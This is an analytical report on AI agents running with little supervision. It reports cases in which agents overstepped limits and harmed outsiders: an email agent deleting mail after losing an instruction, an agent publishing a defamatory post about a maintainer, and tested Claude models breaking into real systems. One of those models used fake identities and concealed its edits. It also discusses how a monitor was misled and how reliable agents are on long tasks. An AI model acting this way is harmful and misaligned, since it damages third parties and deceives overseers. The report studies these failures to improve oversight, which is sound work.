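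*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the missing rule causes the violation. Chen gave agents a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to do something that would break it. None of the seven models tested broke the rule while the full conversation was in view, but after compaction they broke it in 30% of trials. In a further test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out, and never when the rule was put back into the same summary.

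The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from summaries by DeepSeek's model. An operator who chooses a careful model to do the work may therefore benefit little if a different model writes the summaries.

Chen deliberately used tight word limits for the summaries, and violations fell from 28% to 7% when the limit rose from 15 words to 300. Newer models may also do better than the ones in these experiments. But even fairly reliable summarizing can lose an instruction over a long run. If each compaction had an independent 90% chance of keeping an instruction, its chance of remaining after ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The true figure might be higher, since an instruction kept in one summary may be easier to keep in the next.

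Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for ordinary company policies but by only 6 for rules against things such as leaking secrets, which the models often refuse to do even without a rule. Deleting old email is a normal task for an assistant, so without Yue's instruction there was little else to stop the model.

An AMRAAM that stops receiving updates can switch to its lost-link rule. An agent whose instruction has dropped out of a summary has no such cue because, as *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out, nobody can detect a summary's errors from the summary alone. An agent designed to pause whenever it lost contact with its operator would not have paused here, because it was still in contact when the instruction went missing.

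### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a charting software library downloaded about 130 million times a month. A maintainer decides which outside contributions go into a project. Matplotlib requires a human who understands the change to vouch for any new code, partly because AI tools have produced a large number of poor submissions.

Around 10 February, MJ Rathbun submitted a change that, by its own measurements, cut the time for one small operation by 36%. Shambaugh closed the request because the task was meant for human newcomers. He had spent longer writing it up as an exercise than he would have spent making the change. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth having.

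The agent responded by looking up Shambaugh's past work and publishing a post of about 1,100 words on its blog, with his name in the title. The post accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom", and the agent then linked to it from the closed request. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that the post also presented invented details as fact. In a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent wrote that the sequence, from submitting the code to the public attack, took two hours. Its list of next steps included watching for Shambaugh's response and perhaps appealing to the other maintainers.

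GitHub, which hosts the project, keeps a public record of each account's activity. With a reader's help, Shambaugh used that record to show that the agent had worked for 59 hours without a long break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The agent published the attack eight hours into this period. It also posted an apology during the 59 hours but left the attack online.

### What the operator had told it

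The operator came forward anonymously about a week later and called the project a "social experiment". According to the operator, the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. It had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer that keeps programs away from the operator's other files). The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent did.

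The operator had also told the agent to schedule its own reminders to check for mentions, find projects and respond to comments. They described their supervision as "five to ten word replies". When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The agent was still raising questions with its operator, who chose to leave them to the agent.

The agent's character came from a text file called SOUL.md, which the operator published and Shambaugh reproduced. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". Its few prohibitions covered being unpleasant and leaking private information, and "everything else" was "fair game". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get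 around a model's safety training.

The file also included an invitation for the agent to edit it. The operator did not know when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech had appeared or changed. If the agent wrote some of them, the operator may not have known what instructions the agent was following when Shambaugh rejected its code.

After the agent reported that people were reacting badly to its post, the operator replied, "you should act more professional". The operator left it running for six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator apologizing to Shambaugh "if" the experiment had harmed him. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive.

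### How much of it was the human's doing?

The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. One line of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say", apparently with a "not" missing. The denial can't be checked because the operator is anonymous and has not published the agent's full logs.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These are his own estimates, and he was the target of the attack, but he set out the evidence on each side in some detail.

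The 59 hours of activity are strong evidence against a lone human impostor, who would have had to sleep. They are much weaker evidence that nobody ordered the attack, because the operator could have started it with a single message that left no trace on GitHub. The agent later commented that its operator's guidance had come only after the incident, but in the same comment it was confused about who had deployed it, and Shambaugh gave the comment little weight. He found it more telling that the agent had apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't look like the work of someone trying to cause trouble.

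If the operator ordered the attack, it was harassment with an AI tool and has little to do with absent supervision. The comparison with Yue's case depends on the more likely explanation, that the operator did not order it.

### What a correction would have had to contain

Yue was watching and knew what was wrong within minutes. To prevent all the damage, a mid-course update telling the model only to make suggestions would have had to reach it between the compaction and the first deletion. She had no reason to send one then, because she had already given that instruction and nothing had gone wrong yet.

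Once the deletions began, the only update the agent needed was "stop." If it had stopped at 6:01, it would have spared any mail it deleted after that. Yue's correction was right and came early enough to save some of her mail, but it had no effect until she reached the computer. If she had been in another city with no other way to end the programs, the deletions would presumably have continued until the agent finished.

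In Shambaugh's case, the update would have had to tell the agent to accept the rejection and not write about him. It would have had to arrive between the rejection and the publication, which were less than two hours apart. An operator who checked every eight hours would have had at most a one in four chance of checking during that time, and one who checked once a day would have had about a one in twelve chance. To be sure of catching the plan, the operator would have had to check at least every two hours, day and night, and the plan would have had to be visible at the time.

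Even that was unlikely to help, because the operator had told the agent to write about its work on a blog instead of sending them messages. The attack was a post on that blog, so it was already public when the operator checked in.

The operator could still have reduced the harm at any time in those six days by telling the agent to take the post down and publish a correction. That instruction would have helped most on the first day. "You should act more professional" was advice about the agent's future manner and did not address the harm already done. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. Within about two days, the news site Ars Technica had also published an article about the affair with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. It later withdrew the article. Deleting the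 original post by then would not have removed what other people had written about it.

A better link between operator and agent might have saved much of Yue's email, but it would not have helped Shambaugh. The operator in his case could already exchange messages with the agent, but no one read the agent's plan and objected to it in time.

### Were these just mistakes in the setup?

Yue called her incident a "rookie mistake", and both incidents were arguably errors of setup. She could have given the agent permission to read her email but not to delete it. She could perhaps have put her rule somewhere that compaction doesn't touch. When Chen placed a rule in the system message, the standing instructions that a program normally preserves, compaction caused no extra violations in the three models tested. When the same rule was an ordinary user instruction, compaction raised the violation rate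 by 50 percentage points. Wang and colleagues kept more than 90% of side constraints by extracting them before compaction and adding them back afterwards. MJ Rathbun's operator could have required approval before anything went on the blog.

Any of these changes would probably have helped, and none needed a more capable model. But the objection assumes users have a lot of foresight. Yue works on AI safety and had tried her agent for weeks on an inbox she didn't mind losing, which is more care than most people take, and her test still missed the one condition that mattered. People also give agents many of their instructions as they think of them. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) notes that much of the context in real interactive sessions consists of user instructions that exist nowhere else. A user can't easily put a rule in a protected place if they only think of it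 halfway through the job.

The objection is stronger against MJ Rathbun's operator, who gave the agent a combative character, a public blog and permission to rewrite its own instructions. The isolated machine and separate accounts protected the operator's own data, but not the strangers whose projects the agent contacted.

Even there, the setup explains only how the attack came about. The Taiwanese crew that launched a live missile by mistake had about two minutes before it hit the trawler and no way to undo the launch, while MJ Rathbun's operator had six days to take the post down.

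## AI agents that attacked real systems during security tests

MJ Rathbun's operator gave it little attention, but agents run by professional safety testers have also harmed strangers. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. In late July, a Claude model also attacked a real software project during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI.

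Like the Harpoon missile that hit the freighter Jag Vivek, these agents searched where their operators had sent them and found the wrong target. Unlike the missile, some of the agents had a great deal of evidence that the target was wrong.

### What Anthropic's testers had set up

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The prompts ruled out internet access but did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do. In each run, the model actively worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours without human input.

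Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that went unnoticed until the company searched its records. It began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 24 July, Anthropic found the three incidents among about 141,000 runs. It contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not detected anything. A fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. In September, Anthropic reported that a later search of about 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as serious.

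### Two companies with nearly the same name

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user in a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions against the intended target, it came across a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that instead. It made the same mistake in four runs. The agent got into a database with several hundred rows of real data, and in the worst run it also deleted a user's account and copied chat histories. It ended that attack only when the company's system stopped responding.

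Opus 4.7 accepted the evidence that the company was real. Its chain of thought, the text a model produces while working out what to do, mentioned "real app users". Anthropic later paused the transcript at various points and questioned the model. It said 89% of the time that the company was real, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission to attack, because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the name matched.

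The model hardly ever examined those reasons. When Anthropic replayed key moments, the model brought up ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays. Yet when Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model answered every time that its actions were not allowed.

### The package that Mythos 5 published

Anthropic was most worried about Claude Mythos 5. The agent published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software, so that the fictional company would download it. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that open new packages to inspect them. One firm's scanner leaked credentials that the agent used to get into the firm's live database. The session timed out while the agent was preparing another package.

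Early in the run, the model wrote that PyPI's defences looked like "the REAL internet" and that, if so, publishing there would be a real attack and "NOT okay". One step later it concluded that the internet was probably simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which was the actual year. When the security scanners installed its package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

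Anthropic tested whether the evidence was just hard to interpret. It gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the results the agent had received, one at a time and without the history of the run. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% of them that way.

The model also became less likely to acknowledge a possible effect on real systems as the run went on, although the evidence had not weakened. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this in up to 88% of answers. The share fell to about 15% within roughly 200 actions and was close to zero when the package went online.

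There is something to say in the model's defence. Its prompt described a closed environment, and many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models really are simulations, so it had good reason to start out expecting one. But even a strong expectation should give way eventually. Suppose a model begins 99% sure that it is in a simulation and then sees clues that are each twice as likely on the real internet. After seven independent clues, the odds that the internet is real are:

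(1/99) × 2⁷ ≈ 1.3

The model is now slightly more likely to be on the real internet than in a simulation. In an actual run the clues are not independent, because a simulation good enough to fake one may fake them all. A model could therefore reasonably update more slowly, but it should not grow more certain that it is in a simulation as evidence against that accumulates.

### Two agents that lost their targets

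An internal research model, which Anthropic has not named, was attacking its assigned machine as intended when the test environment shut that machine down after 24 hours. The agent searched for the machine and reached the internet. It used about 50,000 tokens to work out whether the systems it had found were real, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It then mistook neighbouring systems for other contestants' targets, broke into one and downloaded files. A few hundred actions later, it recognised the name of a real company, decided that the company was out of bounds and stopped.

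In July, Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign because the model that had stopped was the newest of the three then under review. But in replays starting from the moment of recognition, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of making it stop, it would take about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance that it had stopped. Anthropic warns that the chances may not be independent, in which case the model might have continued indefinitely.

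The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but another misconfiguration stopped the command from working. It tried to end the task seven more times. It also got into a third party's machine, changed the machine's settings and read one person's private information. The agent considered that it might be attacking somebody unrelated in only 1% of its recorded reasoning. The run ended when the agent used up its token budget.

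The 1907 Hague rules require a torpedo to become harmless once it has missed, but neither of these agents had a working way to stop after losing its target. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run and allowed the model to end an impossible task, it ended the task every time within four turns of losing the target. Giving both agents a working way to stop would probably have prevented the incidents and taken very little effort.

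### From operational failure to misalignment

In its July report, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models "believed" that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. By September, the company had changed its view and described two faults in the models themselves, saying that they read evidence in a biased way and persisted recklessly with the task. It also regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written.

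Both explanations can be true. Anthropic still thinks none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been closed off as planned. A working limit on what an agent can reach protects outsiders whether the agent is misinformed or reckless. But the models' behaviour matters when that limit fails, as it did here without anybody knowing.

### The attack on a maintainer in July

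UK AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had switched off the developers' safeguards and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute ran one challenge 122 times across seven models, and in ten of those runs agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes 17 of these actions to Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs.

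In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic called this conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic had found no concealment in its own four incidents.

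The maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no real-world harm. It admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. One agent also left accounts and instructions on GitHub, which later agents found and used. Stopping the first agent would not have removed those accounts and instructions.

These actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring, rather than anyone watching the test, flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour, much faster than Anthropic's testers. The institute paused its riskiest tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since added tighter internet controls and live monitoring.

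This agent also had evidence that its targets were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes its reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real", but the agent still treated the developers as part of the exercise. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made agents think that no solution existed within the test's bounds, which may have led them to attack outsiders. But some agents did so even with the correct instructions.

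### Replaying the attack with the truth added

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the agent. They went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code and had a program summarize the conversation. They then added up to 16 statements to the summary. The statements made it increasingly clear that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real.

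The researchers used nine versions, with 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16 statements. They let each model resume work from each version 25 times, for 225 runs per model. Each run lasted up to 50 turns, and another program simulated the responses so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they used each version to ask the model direct questions about the maintainer.

The added statements did not lower Mythos 5's attack rate. With all 16 included, it continued the attack in every one of 25 runs. That makes a true rate below about 89% unlikely, though the sample is too small to show that the rate is 100%. The statements did change the model's answers. After about four of them, it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds.

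The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. This is concerning, as Järviniemi and colleagues say, but the order reduced attacks far more than the 16 facts had.

Anthropic's replays of its own incidents show much the same pattern. The rates below come from experiments that measured different things, so they are best compared within each row.

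| Replay | What the researchers added | Rate without it | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, real company | A record showing an established business | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7, real company | A notice that access is not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7, real company | An operator's note forbidding access | 69% | 0% |
| Mythos 5, PyPI | Signs that the internet is real | About 45% | About 45% |
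| Mythos 5, PyPI | A reminder of what is in bounds, just before the action | 100% | 10% |
| Mythos 5, PyPI | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 100% | 60% |
| Mythos 5, maintainer | 16 statements that the target is real and uninvolved | About 100% | 100% |
| Mythos 5, maintainer | "DO NOT ATTACK", on top of the 16 statements | 100% | 12% |

Instructions about what was allowed had a large effect, but evidence that the target was real made almost no difference, with one exception. When Anthropic inserted a blunt line into a tool's output stating that the machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went on to publish the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. The institute's statements may have had less effect partly because they were in a summary of earlier work, while Anthropic's line was among the last things the model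 had read.

The reminder in Anthropic's replay had much less effect within three turns, although it was still visible. Summer Yue's instruction probably failed because a summary had left it out, whereas Mythos 5 could override an instruction by continuing what it had been doing, even when the instruction was still there.

### How far to trust the replays

Every replay was a simulation, and models that correctly called it fake could have inflated the attack rates. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these results for that reason. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, most of the other models called the outside services real more often than simulated, so the problem is probably smaller for them.

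The replays also began in the middle of an attack. A model that learned at the start that the maintainer was a stranger might never have attacked. A separate copy of the model answered the questions, so no model admitted the harm and then went ahead with the attack in the same conversation. The question may have prompted that copy to consider harm that the attacking agent had never thought about. Across the models tested, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

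When Mythos 5 had admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked it in the same conversation why it was continuing. In 56% of cases, the model withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in 7% of cases, so asking an agent whether it is doing harm is a poor substitute for stopping it.

Mythos 5 was the worst model tested, but six of the seven models in the institute's main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would hurt a real person. The gap between their answers and their actions was narrower when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents at other developers, and Meta and Google have confirmed that their models got into real outside systems during tests.

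Newer Claude models did better. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the reason. Anthropic credits better training. When training Mythos 5, it dropped some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure, which it now calls a mistake. A version trained with more of these exercises showed less biased reasoning. The institute replies that the newer models also suspect far more often that their alignment is being tested, and may behave well for that reason. Both explanations could be right, and these experiments can't separate them.

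### Missing evidence and discounted evidence

The missile comparison fits the start of these incidents well. The US Navy had closed an area of sea before firing into it, and Anthropic thought it had closed a network before running its agents there. Both operators were wrong about the area their system would search, which contained third parties. Opus 4.7's error is especially similar because it could reach two companies with almost the same name, much as the Harpoon could reach both the hulk and the freighter.

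The comparison stops holding once the agent has evidence of the mistake. The Harpoon's seeker lacked that evidence, which a better sensor or a mid-course update might have supplied. Mythos 5 had the evidence and discounted it, so supplying more did little good. Adding the missing fact and running the system again, as in the replays, is a practical way to tell the two faults apart. If the attacks stop, the system lacked information, but if they continue at the same rate, the fault lies in how it uses the information it has.

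By this test, Mythos 5's attack on the maintainer was a clear case of discounting. Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and found no comparably bad arguments for thinking the maintainer was real. An honest but clumsy reasoner should make mistakes in both directions. In one argument, Mythos 5 noted that the project matched the theme of the exercise, although it had found the project by searching for that theme. In effect, it drew its own acquisition basket and treated whatever was inside as the intended target.

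Opus 4.7 falls somewhere in between. A notice that access was not permitted cut its attacks by two thirds, so missing information about permission was part of the problem. But even without the notice, it had enough information to tell that nobody had given it permission, and when asked, it answered that nobody had.

There was also more time to intervene than with the Harpoon, which flew for only minutes. Mythos 5 settled on its plan at around action 67 of 1,881 and published the package at around action 1,400. If its actions were evenly spaced, anyone reading along would have had between 7 and 24 hours to end the run. A person who knew that the network was supposed to be closed would hardly have needed to judge the model's arguments, because an agent opening accounts on outside websites showed that something had gone wrong.

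An automated monitor might have missed the attack. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring programs over the transcript, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's claims about a simulation led the program to treat the actions as having no real consequences. When the program had only the actions and their results, without the agent's reasoning, it flagged about half.

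## How long AI agents work unwatched, and how reliably

In Anthropic's security tests, agents worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours without human input. In everyday use, most stretches of unsupervised work last less than a minute, although the longest have grown.

A missile's maximum range is how far it can fly, and its effective range is the distance at which a shot has a reasonable chance of hitting. An agent's maximum range is roughly its running time, from when it starts until it stops or somebody stops it. Its effective range is closer to its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need.

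A missile fired from too far away slows down and falls, but an AI agent given a task too long for it to complete reliably may keep trying, as Claude Opus 4.7 did before it attacked the wrong company.

### The length of a run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. It measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months.

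The longest turns did get longer. In early October 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by early January 2026, one in a thousand lasted more than 45. That threshold then fell to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suspects it fell partly because the number of users doubled and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

The rise was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the rise came partly from users growing more trusting and more ambitious, as well as from better models. It concludes that its models can handle more independence than people give them. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but data from its own staff gives it some support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the number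 of times they stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

These figures cover only interactive sessions, in which a person had opened the program and was probably nearby. They leave out agents that work overnight or on a schedule, which are the most likely to run unwatched. MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of activity would not have been included. The figures also predate the switch to auto mode in August 2026.

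Anthropic has a wider but less detailed view of the agents that other companies build on its models, because it can see their individual tool calls but can't reliably join them into runs. In a sample of nearly a million calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex, which are the hardest to check. Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.

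Only 0.8% of the calls looked irreversible, such as an email to a customer, but at that average rate an agent that makes 300 calls would take two or three irreversible actions. These actions are surely concentrated in certain jobs, so in 300 calls a coding agent may take none and a customer-service agent may take dozens.

### Approving less, interrupting more

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they use automatic approval more often, but they also interrupt it more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with every action approved automatically about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, they did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users interrupted it in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for those with about ten sessions.

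Anthropic argues that these users still oversee their agents, but in a different way. A newcomer who approves each step has little need to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. The change may not reduce safety much, since most people in Anthropic's later experiment approved a planted dangerous command.

The interruption rate is weaker evidence of good supervision than it appears. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Others came because the agent was slow or doing too much, or because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent in about 3% of turns. The rate is also an average over turns that mostly last under a minute, when the user has probably not yet looked away, so it doesn't show whether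 anyone is still watching in the fortieth minute. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more attentive, or more technically skilled, from the start.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. On complex tasks, it did so more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. These pauses are useful because they don't depend on the operator's attention. But only 11% of them were to get approval before an action. Another 12% were to request missing credentials or access, and granting those requests gives the agent more access.

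An agent can ask only about doubts that come up in its reasoning, and Opus 4.7 rarely considered whether it had permission to attack the real company.

### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known estimates of effective range. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. Agents then try each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's success rate from the time a task takes humans, and finds the task length at which the predicted rate is 50% or 80%.

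The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. METR estimated in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes the 80% figure as more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review.

Both kinds of horizon are uncertain. In March, METR fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the METR researcher Cotra (2026) estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because few tasks were long enough to challenge the model. Of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 took people eight hours or more.

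The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in them as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence that horizons are growing quickly than of how long any one horizon is.

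METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

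The models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR had them design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for unsupervised work because deciding whether an action fits the operator's wishes is closer to judgement than to coding.

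### Shorter horizons on real work

METR's standard tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can check the result, which is seldom true of office work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks from its own staff. In October, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without any help, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

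Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with the predictions of METR's trend. His ratios imply that the 80% horizon on real research work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's tasks puts the horizon for the same models at more than six hours.

The gap probably overstates how unreliable the agents are. Some of the tasks researchers assign may be impossible, or too vague for anyone to do without asking questions. If a fifth of tasks were impossible at every length, no agent could exceed 80% at any length, however good it was at the rest. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve. Still, an operator has to deal with the tasks people really assign, including the vague ones. Hong (2026) also reports a shortfall in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at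 real work?* The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

A time horizon measured on well-specified tasks is a little like a missile's range against a target that flies straight. It is a fair way to compare two models, but an operator who relied on it for ordinary work would expect too much of the agent.

### The half-life model

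An operator who wants to leave an agent alone usually needs a success rate above 80%, but METR publishes no 99% horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to estimate it in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He suggested that a long task is a series of smaller ones, and that failing any of them fails the whole task. In the simplest version, the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured by how long the work would take a human. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. It gives the success rate a half-life, as in radioactive decay, so the rate halves each time the task grows by a fixed length.

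Let *H* be the 50% horizon. A task of length *H* succeeds half the time. A task twice as long requires the agent to get through two such stretches, so it succeeds a quarter of the time. In general, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is:

P(success) = 2^(−t/H)

Solving for *t* gives the longest task the agent can complete at a success rate *p*:

t = H × log₂(1/p)

The table applies this to a horizon of 10 hours and to one of 40 hours, about a work week.

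| Success rate | Longest task, H = 10 hours | Longest task, H = 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 12.9 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 6.1 hours |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 3.5 minutes |

Raising the required reliability from 99% to 99.9% makes the task an agent can complete about ten times shorter. The horizon has to grow tenfold to regain that length, which takes about 3.3 doublings, or a year at one doubling every 3.6 months. If the model is right, an agent that can do a given job 99% of the time should manage 99.9% about a year later.

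### How well the half-life fits

If the model is right, every agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, since log₂(1/0.8) is about 0.32. For Opus 4.6 that would be about 4 hours 40 minutes, but METR estimated 1 hour 3 minutes, a fourteenth of the 50% horizon. The correction in March was far too small to close that gap. GPT-4, from 2023, had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 37 seconds, a ratio of between a sixth and a seventh.

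Results on OpenAI's research tasks also support this. The success rate was 46% on tasks of about three hours. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, the success rate would be 80% on tasks of around 50 minutes, whereas Naam's comparison implies 12 minutes for that success rate.

Agents therefore fail at short tasks more often than the model predicts, given how well they do at long ones. A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of just over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the hazard had been constant and the same for every task, GPT-5 would have had mixed results on nearly all of them.

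Mixing easy and hard tasks is enough to produce the pattern, even if each task has a constant hazard of its own. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 100 hours on half of an operator's tasks and one hour on the other half. Its 50% horizon across all the tasks is about 4.9 hours. Under the half-life formula, the 80% horizon would then be 95 minutes, but it is actually about 44 minutes because the hard tasks start to fail almost at once.

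In this example, an operator who learned which tasks were easy for the agent could safely leave it alone with them for much longer than any average suggests. Trying again would help less than it seems. If failures were pure chance, two attempts at a task with a 50% success rate would produce at least one success 75% of the time. For a set of tasks like GPT-5's, the figure is about 58% if each task in the mixed third is treated as a coin flip.

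Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested more directly whether tasks that take humans longer are harder for AI, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. For an agent with a 10-hour half-life, Ord's formula predicts a failure rate of 3.4% on 30-minute tasks and 0.35% on 3-minute tasks. Fithian's curve suggests that the two rates should be much closer, so shortening a task from half an hour to a few minutes may improve reliability only slightly.

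Ord noticed that the constant-hazard model did not fit people. Their success rates on METR's tasks fell more slowly with task length than the model predicts, perhaps because people are better at spotting and repairing their own mistakes. Agents that learn to do the same should also fit the model less well.

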